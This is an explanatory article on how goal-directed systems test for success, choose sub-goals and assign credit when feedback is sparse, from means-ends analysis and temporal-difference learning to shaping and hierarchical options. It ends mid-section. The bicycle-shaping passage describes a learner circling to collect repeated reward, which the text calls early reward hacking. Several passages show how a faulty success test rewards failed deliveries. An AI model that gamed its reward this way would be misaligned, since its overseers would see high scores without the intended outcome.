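# How goal-directed systems judge success, choose sub-goals and assign credit when feedback is sparse

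## What a system needs in order to know that it has reached a goal

A goal-directed system is a machine or program that chooses its actions to bring about a particular result. A thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees is a simple example, while a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model repairing software are more complicated ones. Each needs a way to tell when it has achieved the result, because otherwise it cannot stop at the right moment or learn from its success. This is easy in chess, since the rules define checkmate and the program can inspect the whole board. Most systems have only indirect evidence, which often arrives only once, at the end of a long series of actions. Researchers in robot planning, reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score) and, more recently, language-model agents have worked on this problem using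 somewhat different terms. The terms below come mostly from reinforcement learning.

### A robot, a parcel and a camera

Suppose a delivery robot must bring a parcel to shelf 14 of a warehouse and can only find out where things are through its camera. The *state* is the full condition of the warehouse at one moment, including where the robot and the parcel are and whether the floor is wet. An *observation* is the information the robot receives about the state, here a camera image. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as driving a metre, lowering its arm or declaring the job finished. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the robot has observed.

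The *reward* is a number the system receives after each action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total large over time. Suppose the robot gets 1 when the parcel lands on shelf 14 and 0 at every other moment. The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from there under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. The usual method multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a state has a value of 1 if the robot's next action will put the parcel on the shelf. If the robot needs twenty actions and will get them all right, the value is 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.14.

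The *goal set* contains every state in which the parcel really is on shelf 14. It has many members, because details such as whether the floor is wet make no difference. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal in nearly this way, as an "equivalence set" of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. A sunny day is therefore a wish rather than a goal, because the agent can't bring it about. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines a goal as a set of states. This definition is awkward for tasks whose steps must happen in order, such as scanning the parcel at the gate and then shelving it, because the parcel ends up in the same position whether or not it was scanned. A designer can enlarge the state to record which steps have happened, but according to the 2025 paper this limits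 how far the method scales.

The *success test* is the procedure that decides, from the available observations, whether the robot has reached the goal. Here it might be a program that checks the image for the label "14" with a box-shaped patch above it. Because the program checks only the image, it can be wrong about whether the parcel is on the shelf. In a *false positive*, the test passes although the parcel is somewhere else, such as on a trolley in front of the shelf, which looks the same from the camera's angle. In a *false negative*, the test fails although the parcel is on the shelf, perhaps because glare hides the label. The robot then keeps pushing a parcel that is already in place. A false positive ends the job early, and if the test also supplies the reward, training will strengthen the actions that left the parcel on the trolley.

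Reaching a goal and recognising it are separate problems, and Shekhar and Latombe (1991) treated them separately in their work on robot motion under uncertain control and sensing. A robot may bring a parcel to the right shelf every time and still never get an image that distinguishes arrival from a near miss. Shekhar and Latombe also found that the two problems interact. The rule that ends a movement can recognise the goal in more cases if it has information about the region where the movement began. A success test can therefore use more than the latest observation. Suppose shelves 14 and 41 look alike through a dirty lens. If a robot that left the north door and drove ten metres could not have reached 41, the record of its route is enough to rule out that shelf.

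Some goals are hard to define even without sensing errors. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must work out its own position from landmarks. This could mean that the robot must determine its position once, or that it must keep track of it for the rest of the run. Similarly, "bring the parcel to shelf 14" does not specify whether the delivery counts if the parcel sits on the shelf for a minute and then slides off.

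### Target states and measures of success

So far the goal has been a condition of the warehouse, but people also use the word for a score that a system tries to raise. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the first kind of goal a target state and the second a success metric. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at. A success metric is a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For the robot, "parcel on shelf 14" is a target state, and parcels delivered per hour is a success metric.

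Reinforcement learning defines goals by a metric. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proposes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives. This is a very general way to describe a task, but unlike a target state, it provides no stopping point. Rolf and Asada therefore do not count "increase the reward" as a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value that the agent could attain.

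The same target state can also be paired with different metrics, which reward different behaviour. If the robot gets 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, a delivery in 20 moves and a delivery in 2,000 moves earn the same total. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on training robots to manipulate objects, uses a common alternative, which gives 0 for each step when the object is close enough to its target and −1 for each step when it isn't. Under this reward, the short delivery totals −19 and the long one −1,999. A designer who wants fast deliveries but chooses the first reward has given the robot no incentive to be quick.

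A metric can measure success from the agent's own perspective or from that of the person trying to direct it. In a comment under *Two Notions of a Goal*, its author explains that he means the agent's perspective. The two can differ. For example, a warehouse manager cares where the parcel is, but the number used to train the robot may reach its maximum while the parcel is still on the trolley.

### Putting the outcome and the goal in the same terms

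A robot given the order "shelf 14" can't compare it directly with its camera image, which is a grid of pixel brightnesses. It has to either convert the image into a shelf number or convert "shelf 14" into a picture of a correctly filled shelf and compare the two pictures.

*ACDC* sets out the standard way of writing this down. A function $\phi$ maps each state $s$ to an "achieved goal" $\phi(s)$, in the same space as the desired goal $g$, and the attempt succeeds when

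$$\|\phi(s) - g\| \le \epsilon .$$

For the parcel, $\phi$ could keep only the parcel's coordinates, $g$ could be the centre of the shelf, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ could be ten centimetres. A designer can get each of these choices wrong. If $\phi$ keeps only the horizontal coordinates, a parcel on the floor under the shelf passes the test. A tolerance of a metre would accept a parcel on shelf 13, while with a tolerance of a millimetre, ordinary measurement noise would cause false negatives. The warehouse robot also has only an estimate of the state from its camera, so it must apply $\phi$ to that estimate, and any error in the estimate affects its judgement of success.

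Coordinates suit parcels but not every goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of systems that set goals for themselves, define a goal more broadly as a pair. One half is a compact description of the goal and the other is a "goal-achievement function" that measures progress towards it. This has room for an instruction to find a red object or a wooden one, which has no single location. It does not make the function easy to write, though. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) locates the main difficulty of the field here, in choosing the space of goals and the measure of distance, which often takes knowledge of the particular task. (Some later systems learn the test from examples, and then inherit whatever is wrong with the examples.)

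Rolf and Asada make the strongest claim about this common description. They argue that an agent cannot learn goals separately from "self-detection", their term for working out what effect its own action has had. For a robot reaching for an object, that means finding its own hand in the camera image. What the robot compares with the goal is the effect of the action, and the action alone settles nothing. They write the reward for taking action $a$ in context $c$ as

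$$r(c,a) = -\|h(c) - f(a)\|^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a).$$

Here $h(c)$ is the goal that the context determines, $f(a)$ is the outcome of the action, and the last two terms contain whatever depends only on the context or only on the action. Other things equal, the reward is highest when the outcome matches the goal.

They claim a constructive proof that any reward or value function fits this form. If so, metrics and target states differ less than they seemed to, because a goal can always be extracted. But the robot still can't tell from the number alone when to stop. The term $e_c(c)$ makes the best attainable reward vary with the context, so a reward of 5 could mean complete success in one context and a poor attempt in another. To tell which, the robot needs $h$ and $f$ separately.

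### Why rare feedback is hard

Suppose the robot now has a perfect success test, and the way to shelf 14 has twenty junctions. At each one the robot turns left or right, and only one sequence of turns leads to the shelf. The test runs once, at the end. A robot that turns at random gets all twenty right with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Every other attempt returns 0, whether the robot made one wrong turn or twenty, and this *sparse feedback* doesn't show how close it came.

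If there is a recognisable checkpoint after every five junctions, with the shelf as the fourth, the route has four segments. A random run of five turns has a 1 in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 chance of being right, so completing all four segments takes 4 × 32 = 128 attempts on average. Each attempt is five turns, making 640 turns in total, compared with about 21 million without checkpoints.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the same argument about a safe. In the example that Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes, the lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Blind search has to go through about half of the 100<sup>10</sup> combinations, which is fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, about 500 trials are enough. (Simon halves his totals because his searcher never repeats a failed setting.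 A robot with that much memory would need about 524,000 attempts without checkpoints and 66 with them.)

The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot can resume from a checkpoint instead of starting over. In a simulator, this usually just means loading a saved state. A real robot has to stay where it is or reliably repeat its first five turns, and if it can't, much of the saving is lost. Simon's story of two watchmakers fits this assumption better than his safe example does. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

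The second assumption is that the robot can tell when it has reached a checkpoint, so every checkpoint needs its own success test. *Preimages*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, includes both requirements in the definition of a plan. Each motion command can end only once the robot can tell that it has achieved the sub-goal, and it has to end in a situation from which the next command will work.

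Recognition is the easier of the two to get wrong. Suppose each checkpoint test accepts the correct run of five turns and also, by mistake, one of the 31 incorrect runs. The test wrongly accepts only about 3 per cent of incorrect runs, but a robot turning at random is as likely to hit on that run as on the correct one. It therefore gets through the first three checkpoints correctly only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, it keeps searching from a place with no route to the shelf, unless it can undo a checkpoint it has already passed.

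Without checkpoints, an imperfect test does even more damage because real successes are rare. If the test at the end of the route wrongly passes one failed delivery in a thousand, the random robot gets about 1,049 false positives for every parcel it delivers to shelf 14, so nearly all the deliveries it learns to treat as successes are failures.

These figures describe the worst case, a robot with no idea where to turn. Simon cautions in a footnote that the safe may overstate the saving, since it treats all arrangements as equally probable. The same caution applies to the junctions, and it is easy to put numbers on it:

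| Chance that each turn is right | Full attempts needed without checkpoints | Single-segment attempts needed with four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 128 |
| 70% | about 1,250 | about 24 |
| 90% | about 8 | about 7 |

How sparse the feedback is depends on the policy as well as the test. A robot that already turns correctly nine times in ten succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, and checkpoints help it comparatively little. But after a failed run, it still has no sign of which turn was the mistake.

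The designer of the delivery robot still has three questions to answer. How can the robot tell from images alone when to stop? Which checkpoints (*sub-goals*) should it aim for on the way, given that a badly chosen one may lie on no useful route? And once the delivery has succeeded or failed, which of the earlier turns deserve the credit or the blame?

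## Hand-written goal tests, delayed reward and shaping, 1957 to 1999

Judging success was easier for the earliest goal-seeking programs than for the delivery robot. They worked on logic problems and puzzles, where a state is a list of symbols that the program can read in full, so a programmer could write a success test that was always correct. Most of the effort went into choosing sub-goals.

### Removing one difference at a time

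*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that proved theorems in logic by working backwards. The program looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the new theorem followed in a single step. If that step relied on another unproved proposition, the program added the proposition to the end of a list of sub-problems, which it worked through in order. Minsky expected harder problems to need a better way to choose which sub-problem to try next. He suggested estimating how much each one would help with the main goal and how much effort it would take, though he admitted researchers knew little about how to estimate either.

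The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the same three researchers began in 1957, chose its sub-goals by looking at what was wrong with the present state. The method, *means-ends analysis*, goes like this:

1. Compare the present state with the goal, and stop if they match.
2. Otherwise, pick the most important difference, using a ranking that the programmer supplied, and set the sub-goal of removing it.
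3. Find an action that removes differences of that kind, using a table that the programmer also supplied.
4. If the action isn't possible yet, treat whatever is missing as a new difference and go back to step 2.

Suppose the delivery robot is at its charging point and the parcel is at the warehouse gate. The parcel is in the wrong place, and carrying it would fix that. To carry the parcel, the robot must be holding it, and to pick it up, the robot must first drive to the gate. Driving has no unmet conditions, so the robot drives, grasps and carries. Newell and Simon's own example was a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can remove, but the car needs a new battery. The parent therefore has to phone a garage, and needs a telephone to do so.

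This is much better than turning at random, but GPS needed its programmer to supply the ranking and the table as well as the goal. It could also fail when the route to a goal first leads away from it. If a fallen pallet blocks the aisle to shelf 14, the robot has to carry the parcel further from the shelf before it can bring it closer. If the programmer had ranked distance as the most important difference, the robot would head straight for the pallet instead.

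### Testing while acting

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram turned the same comparison into a general unit of behaviour in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They called it test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE, and illustrated it with someone hammering a nail. The person tests whether the nail's head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, tests again, and stops once it is flush. Each strike contains smaller loops of the same kind, such as lifting the hammer until it is high enough.

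As drawn, the loop ends only when the test passes. If the nail hits a knot and can't go any further, the test keeps failing and the hammering never ends. The same happens if the test wrongly keeps failing after the nail is fully in.

GPS could rely on its actions, because applying a rule of logic to an expression always gives the expected result. A robot's actions sometimes fail, for example when its gripper slips, so planners for robots need *execution monitoring*, checking during a plan whether each step has had its expected effect. An early example is PLANEX, which Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described in 1972. It carried out plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. For each point in a plan, PLANEX had a list of the facts that must hold for the remaining steps to work. Before acting, it compared these lists with the robot's current model of the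 room, starting from the end of the plan, and resumed at the latest point whose list held. This let Shakey repeat a push that had failed or skip a step that had become unnecessary.

Current planners still work in much the same way. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a system in which each action comes with the values it should produce, and a monitor compares them with the actual ones. Every goal also has a condition for success and another for being unachievable, and the system drops the goal when either holds. The second condition lets the system give up on a goal it can't achieve, which TOTE has no way to do. If the goal happens to come true before the plan is finished, the system abandons the rest of the plan.

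One of their test cases is a simulated boat that rescues people after a tsunami. Waves can knock survivors overboard on the way back, but the boat's controller detects the loss only at the base, when the boat delivers fewer people than the controller had recorded on board. The controller then sets a goal of returning to the area it last searched. Until the delivery, its count is wrong, so any success test that relies on that count will be wrong too.

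### Sub-goals that undo each other

A planner that achieves its sub-goals one at a time can go wrong even if its actions and tests are perfect. The standard example is named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his 1973 MIT thesis. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

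"A on B" and "B on C" look like two natural sub-goals. A planner that finishes one before it starts the other, and returns to any that it has undone, makes these moves:

| Sub-goal attempted first | Moves |
|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B |
| Neither (steps interleaved) | C to table, B onto C, A onto B |

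In the top row, the planner moves C off A and puts A on B. It now can't move B without taking A off, which undoes the sub-goal it just achieved. Putting B on C first is worse, because this buries A under both other blocks. The three-move solution starts on "A on B" by clearing A, interrupts that sub-goal to put B on C, and then finishes it.

Protecting achieved sub-goals doesn't help, because a planner that has put A on B and may not undo this cannot then put B on C. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1975) instead left the order of steps open until it had checked which steps would interfere with one another.

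The blocks example also shows why a count of achieved sub-goals is a poor success test. By the fourth move in the top row, the planner has achieved both "A on B" and "B on C" at some point, but A is on the table. A test for the whole goal has to check both conditions at the same moment. Checkpoints reduced the search in Simon's safe because earlier sub-goals stayed achieved, with each dial remaining at its correct setting while the searcher turned the next.

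### Minsky and the million decisions

In these planners, the programmer wrote down what each action does. A learning system has to find out which of its decisions were good, often from only the final result. Minsky gave this problem its usual name, *credit assignment*. He used the example of a win at chess and asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

If a task takes a million decisions, a system could give each of them a millionth of the credit. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions are largely independent, but thought such systems could solve only easy problems. His example of a failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them on tasks such as combining two bits, and after each success made that program's instructions more likely to appear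 again in the same places. It solved some very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as chance would have.

Minsky blamed the learning machine's poor results on credit assignment, because an instruction is useful only together with the others in its group and it makes little sense to reward it separately. Later versions performed almost as well as chance, which their designers took as evidence that a learning machine could be based on counting successes. Minsky argued instead that the changes had just made the search more random. The designers succeeded when they split a problem into parts and solved them in sequence, but that version used no reward.

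Minsky sided with Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" gave a machine enough information to learn in any reasonable time. Newell wanted to measure success by sub-goals. The system strengthens the rules that proposed a goal's sub-goals if it achieves the goal, and weakens them if it doesn't. This gives a learner far more feedback per game, but it can also strengthen a useless sub-goal that happened to precede a win.

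Minsky also suggested a machine that learns which signals have usually come before a reward and then treats those signals as rewards. Such a machine could eventually do without its trainer, but he warned that its values might drift until they were no longer useful to it.

The most successful learning program he knew of was Arthur Samuel's checkers player. It scored positions with a formula and compared the current position's score with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. It treated the difference as an error in the formula and adjusted the formula to reduce it. The program could therefore learn at every move, without waiting for the game to end.

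### Moving credit back one step at a time

Richard Sutton developed this idea into a general method, *temporal-difference learning*, in a 1988 paper. After each move, the system compares its old estimate of a state's value with a slightly better-informed one, made up of the reward it has just received and the value of the state it has reached:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

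Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the old state, $s'$ is the new state, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of it each update corrects.

Suppose a route has three states, A, B and C, followed by the goal. The system receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal. $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and all the values start at 0. The goal's value stays at 0 because the episode (one complete attempt) ends there.

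Credit moves back one state per episode. In episode 1, moving from A to B earns no reward and leads to a state with value 0, so A stays at 0. B stays at 0 for the same reason. The move from C to the goal earns 1, which gives an error of 1, and C rises to 0.5. In episode 2, A stays at 0 because B is still at 0 when A is updated. B now leads to a state worth 0.5, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and it rises to 0.225. In episode 3, A leads to a state with a non-zero value for the first time and rises to about 0.10.

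This is slow on a long route. With twenty junctions, the junction at the start gets no credit until the twentieth success. *Eligibility traces* speed things up by recording which states the system has recently visited. On each visit, a state's trace $e(s)$ goes up by 1, and on every later step it shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The system then uses each temporal-difference error, $\delta$, to update every state in proportion to its trace:

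$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta\,e(s).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8, traces shrink by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the system reaches the goal in episode 1, the trace is 1 for C, 0.72 for B and about 0.52 for A. All three states therefore get some credit at once:

| Episode | A, one step | B, one step | C, one step | A, traces | B, traces | C, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
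| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

With traces, A has as much credit after one episode as it would otherwise have after four. But traces assign credit by how recently a state was visited, whether or not it helped. If the robot drives a pointless loop shortly before delivering a parcel, the states in the loop get credit too. Traces also spread the error from a false positive faster. If the success test wrongly counts a parcel on the trolley as delivered, one-step learning at first raises only the value of the last state, while traces immediately raise values all along the route to the trolley.

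Temporal-difference learning showed that Newell had been too pessimistic about learning from wins and losses, at least in some games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned from the results of games against itself and came close to the best human players. It needed about 1.5 million games, so Newell was right that each result contained little information. Backgammon also suits this method because even random play always produces a winner. By contrast, the robot with twenty junctions has to make about a million random attempts before its first success, and until then both methods in the table leave every value at 0.

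### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Shaping* addresses this by adding rewards for apparent progress. A designer could reward the robot for every metre it brings the parcel closer to the shelf, much as some designers now reward web agents for reaching milestones. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online lecture notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler actions.

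Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried shaping on a simulated bicycle. The learner had to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. It used Sarsa with eligibility traces. Sarsa is a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in a state. In their early experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

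Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that the reward function favoured this behaviour. On one half of each circle the bicycle approached the goal and collected reward, and on the other half it moved away without penalty. The bicycle did make progress each time it was rewarded, but the mistake was to reward the same progress again on every lap. This is an early case of what people now call reward hacking, where a system earns high reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

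### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards for progress without this risk. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, as a rough guess of how promising the state is. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the system then receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs something. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (According to *Reward Shaping*, the operations researcher Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

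To see why, add up the bonuses over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, discounting as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after $T$ steps all that remains is

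$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the attempt never ends and the potentials stay within a fixed range, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

For example, a parcel starts 4 metres from the shelf, and the robot can move it one metre at a time. The task reward is 1 for delivery, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to minus the distance, so it is −4 at the start and 0 on the shelf. The table compares shaping based on this potential with a bonus like the bicycle's, which adds 1 for each metre the parcel moves towards the shelf and subtracts nothing for each metre it moves away. All the figures are discounted totals.

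| Behaviour | Task reward | Bicycle-style bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the shelf | 0.73 | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| One metre forward and back, for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

Under the bicycle-style bonus, pacing back and forth earns a total of 5.26, more than the 4.17 for delivering the parcel. The potential-based bonus adds 4 to all three behaviours, so they differ only in task reward and delivery earns the most.

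With discounting, an agent can receive bonuses for standing still or circling. At a potential of −4, each step on the spot gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4, and the discounted bonuses add up to 4 over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, notes that individual moves around a loop may well give a bonus, but a policy can't raise its total by looping. Without discounting, the bonuses around a complete loop add up to exactly zero.

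Klassen's version of the proof is based on individual actions instead of whole attempts. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their order stays the same. This holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is also nearly the best under the original reward. This is useful in practice because learners rarely find the best policy.

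Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus for individual moves is always safe if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what the task reward is. The only exceptions are trivial changes, such as doubling every reward.

### How an attempt must end

The cancelling argument can fail when attempts end, as deliveries do. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why. The system receives a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on the next move. A final state has no next move, so the system keeps that state's potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

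Suppose an attempt can end with the parcel on the shelf or on the trolley in front of it, and the success test correctly gives 1 for the shelf and 0 for the trolley. The designer has misjudged the potentials, assigning 8 to the shelf and 10 to the trolley. Leaving out discounting and the starting potential, which is the same for both, the robot's total is 9 for the shelf and 10 for the trolley, so the best policy is to leave the parcel on the trolley. If both final potentials are set to zero, the totals are 1 and 0, and the misjudgement no longer affects the best policy.

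This safety can slow learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the only task reward is for reaching the goal, zero potential at the end gives every failed attempt from the same start the same total. A robot that stops one metre from the shelf gets the same total as one that never left the gate. The bonuses along the way can still guide a learner that updates after each move, but a learner that compares only the totals of whole attempts still gets only sparse feedback. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

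### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a learner may still take a very long time to find that policy. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong. If a designer confused shelves 14 and 41, the potential could rise towards the wrong shelf. Delivering to shelf 14 would still be the best policy, but the robot would first have to learn to ignore the bonuses, and it might do worse than with no shaping.

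In a 2003 result that Bahrpeyma reviews, Eric Wiewiora showed that for simple learners that store a separate value for each action in each state, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the values at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. Shaping is therefore a first guess that experience must correct if it is wrong. The equivalence holds only if the learner chooses actions by comparing their values within a state, and it may not hold for neural networks, which most current systems use.

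A well-chosen potential can speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a grid where each attempted move worked 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps left, and the shaped learner improved faster than the unshaped one, even when they halved the potential. In another grid, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose as the learner collected flags, which rewarded sub-goals without making it worthwhile to collect flags in a loop.

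The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Learning would then be easy, because the correct shaped values would all be zero. But as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) observes, a designer who knew the true values would already have solved the task. The paper instead proposes using the learner's current value estimates as the potential and updating it as they improve.

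The potential can change without breaking the guarantee if each bonus uses the old state's potential at the time the system leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the system arrives. Otherwise the terms no longer cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses this result to keep improving its potential during training, with guidance from models that interpret both images and text.

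Potential-based shaping cannot correct a mistake in the task reward, whatever potential is chosen. If the success test accepts a parcel on the trolley, and the trolley is easier to reach than the shelf, shaping preserves the policy of leaving the parcel there. With a good potential, the robot will learn that policy sooner.

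## Hierarchies built on sub-goals supplied by the designer, 1993 to 2003

With potential-based shaping, a single policy still has to learn the whole route. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a higher level picks sub-goals or skills and a lower level carries them out, so each level has a shorter task to learn. In the first such systems, the designer usually supplied the sub-goals and a success test for each.

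### A manager that pays for obedience

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *feudal reinforcement learning* in 1993. A manager gives a worker an order, such as "drive to the south door of the warehouse", and rewards the worker for carrying it out whether or not the overall task succeeds. A worker told to reach the first checkpoint on the route with twenty junctions can earn rewards long before the first successful delivery.

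The arrangement also solves part of the credit assignment problem. Suppose the worker reaches the south door as ordered, but the aisle beyond it is blocked. The worker keeps its reward because it carried out a bad order well. The manager learns from the task reward, so it lowers its estimate of that order's value.

The drawback is that the worker learns to do whatever passes the manager's test, and its reward does not reflect what happens afterwards. Alignment theorists later worried about sub-agents whose aims diverge from those of the level above. Dietterich (2000) raised a technical objection in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, writing that Dayan and Hinton's algorithm suited only a specific kind of problem and did not converge to any well-defined best policy.

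### A choice that lasts several steps

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the most widely used definition of a skill, which they called an *option*. An option has three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy that it follows while it runs, and a stopping condition. The option "go to the north door" might start anywhere in the left-hand room and steer towards the door. Its stopping condition, written $\beta(s)$, is the probability of stopping in state $s$, in this case 1 at the north door and 0 everywhere else.

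The higher level picks an option and waits for it to stop. If the option lasts $k$ steps and stops in state $s'$, the value of the state where it started is

$$V(s) = E\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s')\,].$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards along the way, and $E$ is an average over all possible outcomes, including different values of $k$. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a decision problem in which choices take varying amounts of time.

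Suppose four options of five turns each cover the twenty junctions, with a reward of 1 on the last turn and a discount factor of 0.9. The state where the last option starts has a value of 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66. Each earlier option's starting state has 0.9<sup>5</sup> times the value of the next one, which gives 0.39, 0.23 and 0.14. A step-by-step calculation also gives 0.14 for the start of the route, but with options, credit moves back five turns at a time, so it reaches the start after four successes instead of twenty.

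An option's stopping condition tests whether its sub-goal has been reached. If the test wrongly detects success, the higher level chooses the next option from the wrong state. If it misses a real success, the option keeps running and the higher level can't choose another.

Stopping doesn't always mean success, though. Dietterich points out that a designer can define an option by an amount of effort, such as driving north for ten metres, with no goal condition. An option might also stop because it has failed. His method therefore tests separately whether each sub-task has ended and whether it ended in a goal state.

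The methods of the late 1990s also differed in how much the designer had to write. In the simplest version of options, the designer wrote a complete policy for each option. Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's "hierarchy of abstract machines" (1998) needed only a partial program, and the system learned how to make the choices the program left open. In Dietterich's method, the designer wrote the tests and specified which actions and smaller sub-tasks each sub-task could use, and the system learned all the policies.

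### Splitting the value of a taxi ride

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, splits the value of a task among its sub-tasks. His main example is a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares that has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to one of the four. The reward is -1 for each action, +20 for a delivery, and -10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The ride consists of two sub-tasks, "get" and "put", which both use a third, "navigate".

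The value of choosing sub-task $a$ while working on task $i$ has two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward expected while $a$ runs. $C(i,s,a)$, the *completion value*, is the reward expected from the end of $a$ until the end of $i$. Since $a$ may have sub-tasks of its own, the method can split $V(a,s)$ again in the same way, down to single actions.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The best ride takes one move, a pick-up, seven moves and a put-down, so its value is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ builds this figure from four stored numbers:

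| Part of the ride | Value |
|---|---|
| Moving one square north | −1 |
| Completing "navigate" after that move | 0 |
| Completing "get" after "navigate" (the pick-up) | −1 |
| Completing the ride after "get" (eight actions, then the reward of 20) | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

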